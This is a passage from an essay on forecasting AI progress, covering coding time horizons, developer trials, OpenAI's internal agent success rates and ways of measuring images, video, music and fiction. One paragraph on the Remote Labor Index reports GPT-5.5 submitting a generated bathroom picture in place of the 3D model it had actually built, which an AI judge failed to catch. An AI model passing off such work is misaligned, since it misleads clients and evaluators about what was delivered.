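The adjustments below are rough judgments. They apply to the number of times the horizon doubles in a year, starting from a coding trend that includes 2026 results.

| Cause | Direction to the end of 2028 | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Still growing | None in 2027 |
| Spending and revenue | Growth may slow | Up to an eighth fewer doublings in 2028 |
| Chips, memory and power | Scarce and more expensive | None for the strongest coding models; allow for higher prices in video |
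| Data | No known shortage for coding | None |
| Better algorithms, with help from AI | Faster | 10–15% more doublings, or 20–30% if the trend ends in 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks | Still raising coding scores, but one-off gains will run out | None for coding; do not apply the coding trend to creative work |
| Anthropic catching up with rivals | Largely finished | Use a speed-up of 1.4 times, not 1.9, for the field as a whole |
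| Delayed releases, pauses and law | Delays may grow | Subtract up to six months of progress over two years for public tools |

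## From test scores to useful software work

Even a carefully adjusted benchmark trend predicts only benchmark scores. Suppose a programmer spends half the week writing code and the other half planning, answering colleagues and reviewing their work. A tool that makes the coding ten times faster cuts it from 50% of the old week to 5%. The same work then takes 55% of a week, so the programmer is about 1.8 times as fast. If checking the tool's code takes another 10% of the old week, the speedup drops to about 1.5 times. Even a perfect tool could at most double the programmer's speed if the other half of the week stayed the same.

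A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon can also make little difference to a programmer whose tasks were already easy for the model. On a curve like METR's, a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours might complete 93% of three-hour tasks, and a model with a 400-hour horizon might complete 99%. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better.

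Work is also messier than a test. Lee points out that tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. An agent that gets each step of a five-step job right 80% of the time will complete the whole job correctly only about a third of the time, unless somebody catches the mistakes. Witkin notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are old, but the newsletter writer Zvi finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still struggles to work out what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems.

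### Trials with working developers

A randomised trial can measure the effect on working time directly. Researchers randomly decide whether the developer may use AI on each task, so the tasks done with and without it should be equally hard on average. METR's 2025 trial had 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The developers worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

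These developers probably had less to gain than most because they knew their code so well. Their tools are also almost two years old now. Still, the gap between what they believed and what was measured is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own speed-up.

The follow-up trial was larger, with around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by November 2025. This time AI seemed to make people faster, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the trial method no longer works well. Some developers declined to join, and some who did join left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand.

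A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks, where AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only seven tasks and measures a cut from 14 hours to 12, or 14%.

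Running agents in parallel also makes the timing unreliable. Someone who runs three agents for two hours, each on its own task, may record two hours per task, or six in total, although only two have passed. METR is looking at other methods, such as using software to analyse transcripts of the agents' work.

Nobody knows how much the raw data understate the true speed-up, so it would be a mistake to draw a trend line from a 19% slowdown to a speed-up of 1.2 and extend it to 2028. The two results support little more than the conclusion that AI tools went from slowing work down in early 2025 to speeding it up in early 2026.

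### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Before an open-source project adopts an agent's code, a maintainer has to review it and decide whether to accept it. METR asked maintainers to review changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

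A change can fix the bug and still be badly written, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. If half of the passing changes have such problems, a model that passes 80% of the tests might produce an acceptable change only 40% of the time. But that estimate is based on agents from 2024 and 2025 that couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. Halving the score is probably too harsh for a current agent that can respond to feedback.

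Review takes time even when the code is good. The investor Tunguz quotes a Stack Overflow survey in which 66% of developers mentioned AI code that was almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI code took longer than writing it themselves. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt the 45% as a measurement of time. The complaint about almost-right code is more informative, because such code takes the longest to check, while code that crashes at once takes a reviewer only seconds.

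### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI has evidence from real requests, because its researchers give work to coding agents all day. It groups these tasks by the estimated time a person would need and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. It excludes cases where the outcome is uncertain.

Between March and October 2026, AI coding tools improved quickly on work that somebody actually wanted done. Their estimated success rate doubled to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The ratio of successes to failures grew almost threefold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones.

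Better models may not explain all of the rise in the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks the agents would fail, the success rate would rise even without better models. But OpenAI also found earlier in the year that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which could lower the rate.

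The definition of success has changed as well. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two reports don't form a consistent series for forecasting.

Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of training launches and 25% of tasks involving code that runs finished models. iXBT also gives rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. It also reports that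 work which looks finished can need substantial correction, so the classifier may be counting some failures as successes.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

Software work also includes deciding what to build and whether an idea is worth the effort. METR tested this kind of judgment in its November 2026 update. Models designed AI evaluations that METR's staff found useless, and they scored philosophical arguments worse than people did, Newsroom America reports. Neither task has a series of earlier results, so a forecaster can tell that models are weak at both but not how quickly they are improving.

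*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research taste using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance.

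Newer models may not be doing better. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed from the test, scores have fallen over time, and OpenAI's models have dropped below chance. This may simply be because the models and the researchers disagree about what good research is. Either way, the coding trend would have been a poor guide to these scores.

METR has also tried measuring usefulness in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. With less than that, the agent would achieve more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in July 2026, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons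 ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The two best models were GPT-5.5, which made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. This was one task, volunteers had already improved the program dozens of times, and newer models have replaced both. Still, a buyer would want more measures like this, because a success rate doesn't include the cost of the attempts.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

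Naam argues that forecasters should rely on data from inside AI companies instead of benchmark projections. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. These horizons are shorter than projections from ability scores by factors of 33 and 41, and shorter than those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, by a factor of more than 100.

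He also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening.

Naam's comparison would be fair only if both sides used similar tasks, human times and rules for success. METR's tasks are clear and possible to complete, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or impossible, or may fail because a tool is broken. If 15% of requests are hopeless, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam has already lengthened his OpenAI figure to allow for this, so hopeless requests can explain only part of the gap.

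The human times probably explain more of the gaps. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the work could be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whose times METR measures. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume a person who knows the code, correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold.

METR counts a task as done when the result passes an automated check, while OpenAI's classifier estimates whether the agent did what the researcher asked. The maintainer study suggests that METR's standard is easier to meet. The part of the gap that comes from this difference is real, and correcting the human times won't remove it.

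The benchmark side of the comparison is also a projection. The figure of almost nine hours (16 minutes times 33) is derived from ability scores, not measured in a METR test. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview at an 80% success rate, which is only about 12 times Naam's 16-minute figure for OpenAI, although newer models would presumably score higher.

METR would probably accept much of the criticism. Thompson, a journalist, quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". METR could fairly reply that its chart compares models under fixed conditions, and that this comparison can be right even if the models' horizons are shorter in office work.

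OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. The calculation below places each rate at the middle of its range on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's type of curve through the two points.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
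| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So Naam's claim holds at 80% success but is much weaker at 50%, where the doubling time of five months is not much longer than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% figures are less certain because they are well below the length of the shortest tasks used in the calculation. If the figures are right, a likely reason is that some share of requests fails however short the task is, which limits reliability without stopping progress on long tasks.

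Slow progress at an 80% success rate matters most to people who want to stop checking an agent's work. An agent that succeeds half the time is already useful where failures are easy to spot and discard. That may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly despite the short 80% horizon. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help combined with a 2024 model, Infobae reports. In another survey, of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. Both choices were hypothetical, and OpenAI sells the agents, but the answers suggest that staff find them useful for jobs longer than 16 minutes.

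With very precise instructions, agents can also go well beyond their measured horizon, as with the browser and the compiler that Cotra mentions. An agent building a compiler can check its progress against a detailed specification, but few ordinary office requests come with one.

### From a benchmark forecast to hours saved

A forecaster can combine this evidence by starting with the benchmark result and lowering it in steps. Suppose a software team wants to know how much time agents will save on its three-hour tasks in autumn 2027.

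1. Project the benchmark. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, a doubling every four months gives 320 hours after a year.
2. Divide by today's gap between the benchmark and real work, at the same success rate. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon was 2.2 hours in October, so the gap is about 18-fold. Dividing 320 hours by 18 leaves about 18 hours.
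3. Check whether real work has been improving more slowly. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled in five months, not four, which gives 2.2 × 2^(12/5), or about 12 hours. This is the better central estimate because it comes from real requests.
4. Convert the horizon into a success rate for the team's own tasks. Three hours is two doublings shorter than 12. On the October curve, each halving of the length adds 0.46 to the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, so the success rate is about 71%. For October 2026, the observed rate was 46%.
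5. Subtract the time people spend on instructions and review. If p is the success rate, T the length of the task and h the human time, then

time saved per task = p × T − h

With 45 minutes of human time, the saving rises from 38 minutes per task in 2026 to 83 minutes in 2027. If three-hour tasks fill half of a 40-hour week, each person saves about four hours a week in 2026 and nine in 2027. The time saved slightly more than doubles while the benchmark horizon grows eightfold.

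The assumed review time matters more than the assumed growth rate. If OpenAI's horizon doubled only every ten months, the team would save almost seven hours a week in 2027, compared with about ten if the horizon reached the 18 hours from the second step. But if instructions and review took 90 minutes instead of 45, the team would lose seven minutes on each task in 2026 and save only 38 minutes on each in 2027. The loss in 2026 resembles the result of METR's first trial, in which AI help took more time than it saved.

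The formula assumes that a failed attempt saves nothing and that the reviewer always notices the failure. It also assumes that the team's work is similar to OpenAI's, although few teams could spend as much on agents. But it leaves out longer jobs that would only become worth handing over in 2027, so the total saving could be larger.

A forecaster who has only a test score for the team's kind of task should multiply it by the share of test-passing work that a reviewer would accept. The maintainer study suggests that this share is about half for older agents. Halving OpenAI's rates would correct for much of the same problem twice, because its classifier is already meant to assess whether the agent did the job.

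The team's own records would be better than any of these numbers from other sources. For its next 30 three-hour tasks, the team can record whether it accepted the agent's work and how many minutes people spent on instructions and review. Repeating this six months later with a similar mix of tasks would let it calculate its own growth rate, though 30 tasks are too few to detect a small change.

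## Measuring progress in images, video and music

Posters and songs have no equivalent of a coding test, so researchers mostly rely on people's preferences.

### How votes become a rating

On Arena, visitors compare two outputs without knowing which models made them, and vote. The site turns the votes into preference ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

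P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If models A and B have equal ratings, A has a 50% chance of winning a comparison. With a 100-point lead, A wins 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of comparisons. A 200-point lead raises that to about 76%, and a 400-point lead gives A ten-to-one odds of winning.

A large difference in rank can reflect a modest difference in how often voters prefer a model's pictures. In late November, for example, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image board in eleventh place with 1296 points, IT之家 reports, against 1430 for the leader, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. For that 134-point gap, the formula predicts that voters will choose the leader's picture over Seedream's 68% of the time.

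### Why a rating has no doubling time

Only the gaps between Arena ratings are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the predicted win rates would stay the same. The zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say a rating has doubled.

Scores from different voting sites can't be compared directly. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had 1,339 points on Artificial Analysis in September and 506 on LLM Stats in October. The gaps between models can't be compared across sites either. GPT Image 2 led the second-placed model by 144 points on LLM Stats, but led the fifth-placed model by only 85 on Artificial Analysis. The sites have different voters, prompts and rivals, and may use different scales. The order at the top is more consistent. Design Arena, another voting site, also ranks models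 from the GPT Image 2 series ahead of most rivals, according to EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026).

A model's rating can also change on a single site. On Arena's board for building web pages, GPT-6 Astra had 1786 points in early October, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). By mid-November it had 1764, a drop somewhat larger than the margins of error would explain. Several strong new models had joined the board in between. New rivals can change the gaps between older models because a single rating doesn't reflect everything voters care about. For instance, xAI's Grok Imagine beat ChatGPT in one comparison of logo designs, although it trails ChatGPT's image model overall.

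Ranks are even less stable. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's video model Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video leaderboard in the top three in early September. Ten weeks later it was eighth, a drop that could have happened without its videos getting any worse.

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by predicting a win rate against one fixed model. For example, they could predict how often voters in December 2027 will prefer the best new image model to GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. A 64% win rate would mean a gain of 100 rating points, and 76% would mean a gain of 200. OpenAI may have withdrawn the old model by then, so the forecaster should save a few hundred of its pictures now, with their prompts.

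### Images

Image generators have improved mostly by losing one obvious defect after another. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, announced in April 2022, could produce a convincing picture of an astronaut on a horse, but it filled signs with nonsense letters and often drew the wrong number of fingers. Midjourney's version 5 drew hands much more reliably in March 2023. That autumn, DALL·E 3 followed longer prompts and could often spell a short phrase.

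In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, so users could ask for changes to an image in conversation. Google's Nano Banana, released that August, was much better at keeping a person's face the same from one edit to the next. GPT Image 2 followed in April 2026 and was much better at producing readable text, International Business Times reports. By September its lead over the second-placed model was the largest Artificial Analysis had ever recorded.

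Image generators took about a year to go from notoriously bad at drawing hands to only occasionally getting them wrong, and closer to three years to improve as much at rendering text. Both kinds of error are easy to count, so a forecaster can track them without preference votes. For example, a forecaster can request 100 posters with specified wording and record how many contain a mistake. Software can do much of the checking.

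A small reduction in errors can make a tool useful quite suddenly. If a model misspells 2% of words, only 36% of its 50-word posters will be free of mistakes (0.98⁵⁰). If it misspells 0.2%, the share rises to 90%. For single-word signs, the same improvement raises the share only from 98% to 99.8%.

### Video

For video, the easiest thing to measure is the length of a single clip.

| Date | Tool | Longest clip | Sound |
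|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Runway Gen-2 | 4 seconds | No |
| December 2024 | OpenAI Sora | 20 seconds | No |
| May 2025 | Google Veo 3 | 8 seconds | Yes |
| November 2026 | Google Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds | Yes |
| November 2026 | ByteDance Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | Yes |

The length of the longest clip in the table doubled about every 14 months from Gen-2 to Seedance 2.5. Measured from Sora instead, the doubling time is more than three years. If these rates continue, the longest clips in late 2028 will be about 100 seconds or 45 seconds, respectively. Neither forecast is very reliable, because clip length is partly a commercial choice. Longer clips cost more to make, and Google's 2025 clips were shorter than Sora's but had a soundtrack, which Sora's lacked.

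The ability to make longer videos may not win a model more votes. In mid-November, Seedance 2.5 ranked seventh on Arena's video leaderboard, one place behind the older Seedance 2.0, according to IT之家. A voter comparing two short clips learns little about how well a model keeps a longer scene coherent.

Physical consistency has no comparable series of measurements. Google admits that its latest model still gets some movements wrong, but nobody publishes how often. A forecaster could measure this by requesting the same 50 scenes, such as a gymnast's somersault or a glass of water tipping over, every six months and recording the share of videos with an impossible movement.

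Control across shots is harder because mistakes accumulate. A 90-minute film made of 30-second clips has 179 joins. If each join has a 99% chance of keeping the characters and setting the same, the chance of an error-free film is about 17%. At 99.9% per join, that chance rises to about 84%. But even at 99%, an editor who can replace bad clips would have only about two joins to repair on average. Video tools can therefore be very useful to filmmakers well before they can make a film alone.

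### Music

Suno's maximum song length rose from two minutes with v3 in March 2024 to eight minutes with v4.5 in May 2025, and it is still eight minutes with v6. Few people want a longer song, so length is no longer a very useful measure of progress.

A blind test measures more directly whether listeners can tell AI music from human music. The streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries that October. People heard three tracks, two of them made by AI, and 97% failed to tell which were which. Someone guessing at random on each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If passing required getting all three right, listeners did worse than chance, which suggests that at least one track misled most of them in the same way.

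The survey used only three tracks, so the result depends heavily on the choice of songs. It is still good evidence that a well-chosen AI song could fool ordinary listeners in late 2025. But a later model can't do much better than 97%, so repeating the test would reveal little about v6. Harder tests are still possible. Deezer's software detects fully AI-generated tracks, and The Verge's reviewers found a weakness in v6 by asking it for deliberate imperfections. A panel of producers who can request changes would probably hear differences that casual listeners miss.

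### When the output already looks right

Preference ratings rise quickly while a common defect disappears, and slowly afterwards. Suppose 60% of an old model's pictures have bad hands and a new model never makes that mistake. If voters always reject bad hands and are otherwise split evenly, the new model wins 60% + 20% = 80% of comparisons, a lead of about 240 Elo points. If only 10% of the old pictures have the defect, the new model wins 55% of comparisons, a lead of about 35 points.

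Something like this may explain why GPT Image 2.6 scored no higher than 2.5 on Arena despite its more consistent edits. A voter who sees one picture from each model would not notice that improvement, though someone who changes the same advertisement twelve times would.

Once the defects are gone, progress depends on control, originality and taste, which are harder to measure. Control is the easiest of the three, because a tester can count the attempts needed to get the requested picture or the unwanted changes each edit introduces. Measuring originality requires looking at many outputs together, because a model could win most of its comparisons while giving every café the same logo. Taste depends on who is judging. Public ratings may not predict what a creative director will approve, so a forecast about professional work needs professional judges.

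Ethan Mollick makes a similar point about AI in general in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, arguing that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make, and it produced a short film from that one prompt, using only code. He rates the film about as good as a human expert's attempt under the same restriction. This is one viewer's opinion of one film, but comparison with an expert's work is a much more demanding standard than counting fingers.

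### Paid projects in the Remote Labor Index

The best measure of how well AI does complete creative jobs is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects include product design, architecture, animation, video and audio, but also other computer work such as data analysis, so it does not measure creative skill alone. Most of the projects were bought from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

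An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, though agreement was easy when nearly every project failed.

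In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or about six. The most common problem was poor quality, which affected 46% of deliverables. Another 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, 18% had corrupted files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed between views. Successes were mostly small audio and image jobs, such as making sound effects or logos and separating a singer from the backing track.

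Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on a benchmark of real freelance jobs by July 2026, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 topped the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. thezvi considers this result enough on its own to show that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were previously impossible.

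Some of the rise came from more favorable test conditions. The first tests limited spending to $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A separate critic agent also inspected the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved results but hasn't published how much of the increase it caused.

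The index also shows that AI tools can get better at creative work by getting better at coding. A Claude model leads the index, even though Claude models don't generate photos or illustrations themselves. An agent can write code for an animation, or operate Blender to make a 3D model and Kdenlive to edit a video. AI tools may improve at these jobs at a pace closer to that of coding than they do at jobs that depend on a single generated picture.

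The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months. That matches the results so far, but it can't continue for long, because a second doubling from 41.3% would exceed 100%. The ratio of passed to failed projects grew about 27-fold in a little over a year, and another year of the same growth would raise the score to about 95%. Without Fable 5.2, the highest score so far would be 21.3%, and the same calculation would give 74%, which is 21 percentage points lower. The changes in set-up make both projections less reliable.

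METR's time horizon doesn't help here, because on this index agents fail long projects no more often than short ones. An agent may finish a piece of digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but be unable to transcribe a short piece of music. Automated scoring is also unreliable. An AI judge that matched human decisions on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the crude 3D model it had built, and catching this required opening the 3D file. A forecast question about the index should therefore specify human judges.

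Even a score of 95% wouldn't mean that AI could replace 95% of designers, because the projects exclude teamwork and conversations with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply full automation of a profession.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work support that argument. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design, and left the models to gather context for themselves. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The next models will probably help clients who give freelancers a clear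 brief sooner than employers who want someone to work out what the brief should be.

### Many more songs than listeners

Better tools can increase the supply of creative work without creating much demand for it. Since introducing its detection software in January 2025, Deezer has published the number of fully AI-generated tracks it receives. The 2025 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025).

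| Date | AI-generated tracks per day |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 |

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days in June but only 1–3% of streams. Deezer's October release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, gives the same range for streams. AI uploads grew ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026, then levelled off. Neither the growth nor the pause is strong evidence of a change in quality, because uploads also depend on how much songs cost to make and whether people can profit from them.

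Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine plays of these tracks make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams on the service.

Low demand doesn't prove that people dislike the songs. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few listeners come across them. New tracks also compete with decades of familiar music, and most new human recordings attract few listeners too. A fairer test would be to recommend new AI and human songs equally often and compare how many people play them again.

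## Measuring progress in writing

The most direct comparison of progress in prose and in code uses two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was more than 20 times as long as GPT-4o's. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared short stories by the two models without knowing which model wrote each one. They chose GPT-5's story 60% of the time at one setting and 63% at another, a lead of only 70 to 90 Elo points.

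Nobody can convert a win rate into a time horizon, so these figures don't show how much slower progress in writing has been. Each percentage comes from 20 pairs of stories, and the 95% intervals (43% to 78% and 46% to 81%) both include 50%, so GPT-5 may have been no better. Still, many readers would have missed any improvement in the stories, while a programmer would have noticed the improvement in code within a day.

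### Routine writing

Summaries, marketing copy and reports need to be measured differently from fiction, because the user mostly wants clear and correct text quickly. Many people already find AI good enough for this. Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* reports that Pangram, a company that detects AI text, estimates that 41% of longer LinkedIn posts use AI.

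People also change little of what AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Edits were so rare and small that the researchers gave up measuring their size and recorded only whether people had made any. Some participants may not have bothered to edit, so light editing is weak evidence that the AI wrote well.

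*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that frontier models overuse constructions that slow readers, such as rare word combinations and nouns turned into verbs, though the effect was smaller in essays than in conversation. TechTarget's *Why AI writing can't be great* argues that ChatGPT was a step up for most people who don't write for a living, but that years later the models still produce the same stock phrases. If so, AI's largest gain in routine writing came early. A company can measure the remaining faults by recording how many minutes its staff spend correcting each AI-drafted report.

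### Blind comparisons of poems and stories

Poetry was an early test of AI writing. In 2021, Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink found that readers slightly preferred human poems to those of GPT-2, an early language model. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and by famous poets. People correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI only 46.6% of the time, and a second group rated the AI poems higher.

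*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a harder test. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, most of them studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree, imitated well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author and a description of what the new passage should contain. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages blind, and no writer judged their own work.

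The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The table shows how often readers thought the AI passage was better written than the human one.

| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. It reports the 70% win rate as 5.42, which is the AI passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's odds: (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7) ≈ 5.4. The table's figures for prompted models come from reversing this calculation for ratios of 0.13 and 1.82.

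*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) counts each pair once by majority vote, which makes the margins larger. On that count, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were prompted, and the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs after the models were fine-tuned.

The passages were short and the researchers supplied the content, so nobody had to invent a plot. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice instead of using their own. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-4o moved experts from preferring the human passages to preferring its passages, without a new underlying model. Fine-tuning and generating a novel's length of text would cost a median of $81 per author.

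Studies published in 2026 mostly find that ordinary readers like AI fiction at least as much as human fiction. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three from literary journals and three by ChatGPT. LiFO's *Έρευνα* reports that the AI stories got higher ratings, but that readers also rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it. The study used ChatGPT 4.0, which is now several generations old, and three stories of each kind are too few to represent AI or human fiction.

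Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People rated 100 AI stories at 3.27 out of 5 for creativity and 100 human stories at 3.16, a difference easily explained by chance. The human stories came from a Reddit forum, so the comparison was mainly with amateur writers.

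These studies can't be combined to show a trend, because the human writers changed as well as the models. A model that matches Reddit users in 2026 is not necessarily better than one that lost to MFA students in 2025.

### Why experts and ordinary readers disagree

Lay and expert judges look for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked their judges to explain each choice, and lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view and how particular images worked, and they objected to passages that explained too much.

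Experts also agree with one another more than general readers do. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement, the MFA-trained readers scored 0.41 when judging the quality of the prompted passages, and the general readers scored 0.08. The general readers' 57% therefore averages very different tastes and is a poor guide to what any one of them will like.

Experience with AI probably also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that MFA-trained readers marked down passages that Pangram's detector flagged as AI, while general readers hardly did. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) describes an experiment with nine people. The four who rarely or never used ChatGPT spotted AI articles at about the rate of chance,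 but the five who used chatbots almost daily together misidentified only one text in 300.

A phrase that seems elegant at first becomes tiresome with repetition. As more people use chatbots, general readers may start to share the experts' complaints, and a model's ratings could fall even if the model hasn't changed. A forecaster comparing ratings from 2026 and 2028 has to allow for this change in readers.

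### When a model is the judge

Having people grade writing is slow and expensive, so many writing benchmarks use a model as the judge. On EQ-Bench Creative Writing, for example, models respond to a fixed set of prompts. The judge then scores each text against a list of qualities, or compares texts in pairs to produce an Elo rating.

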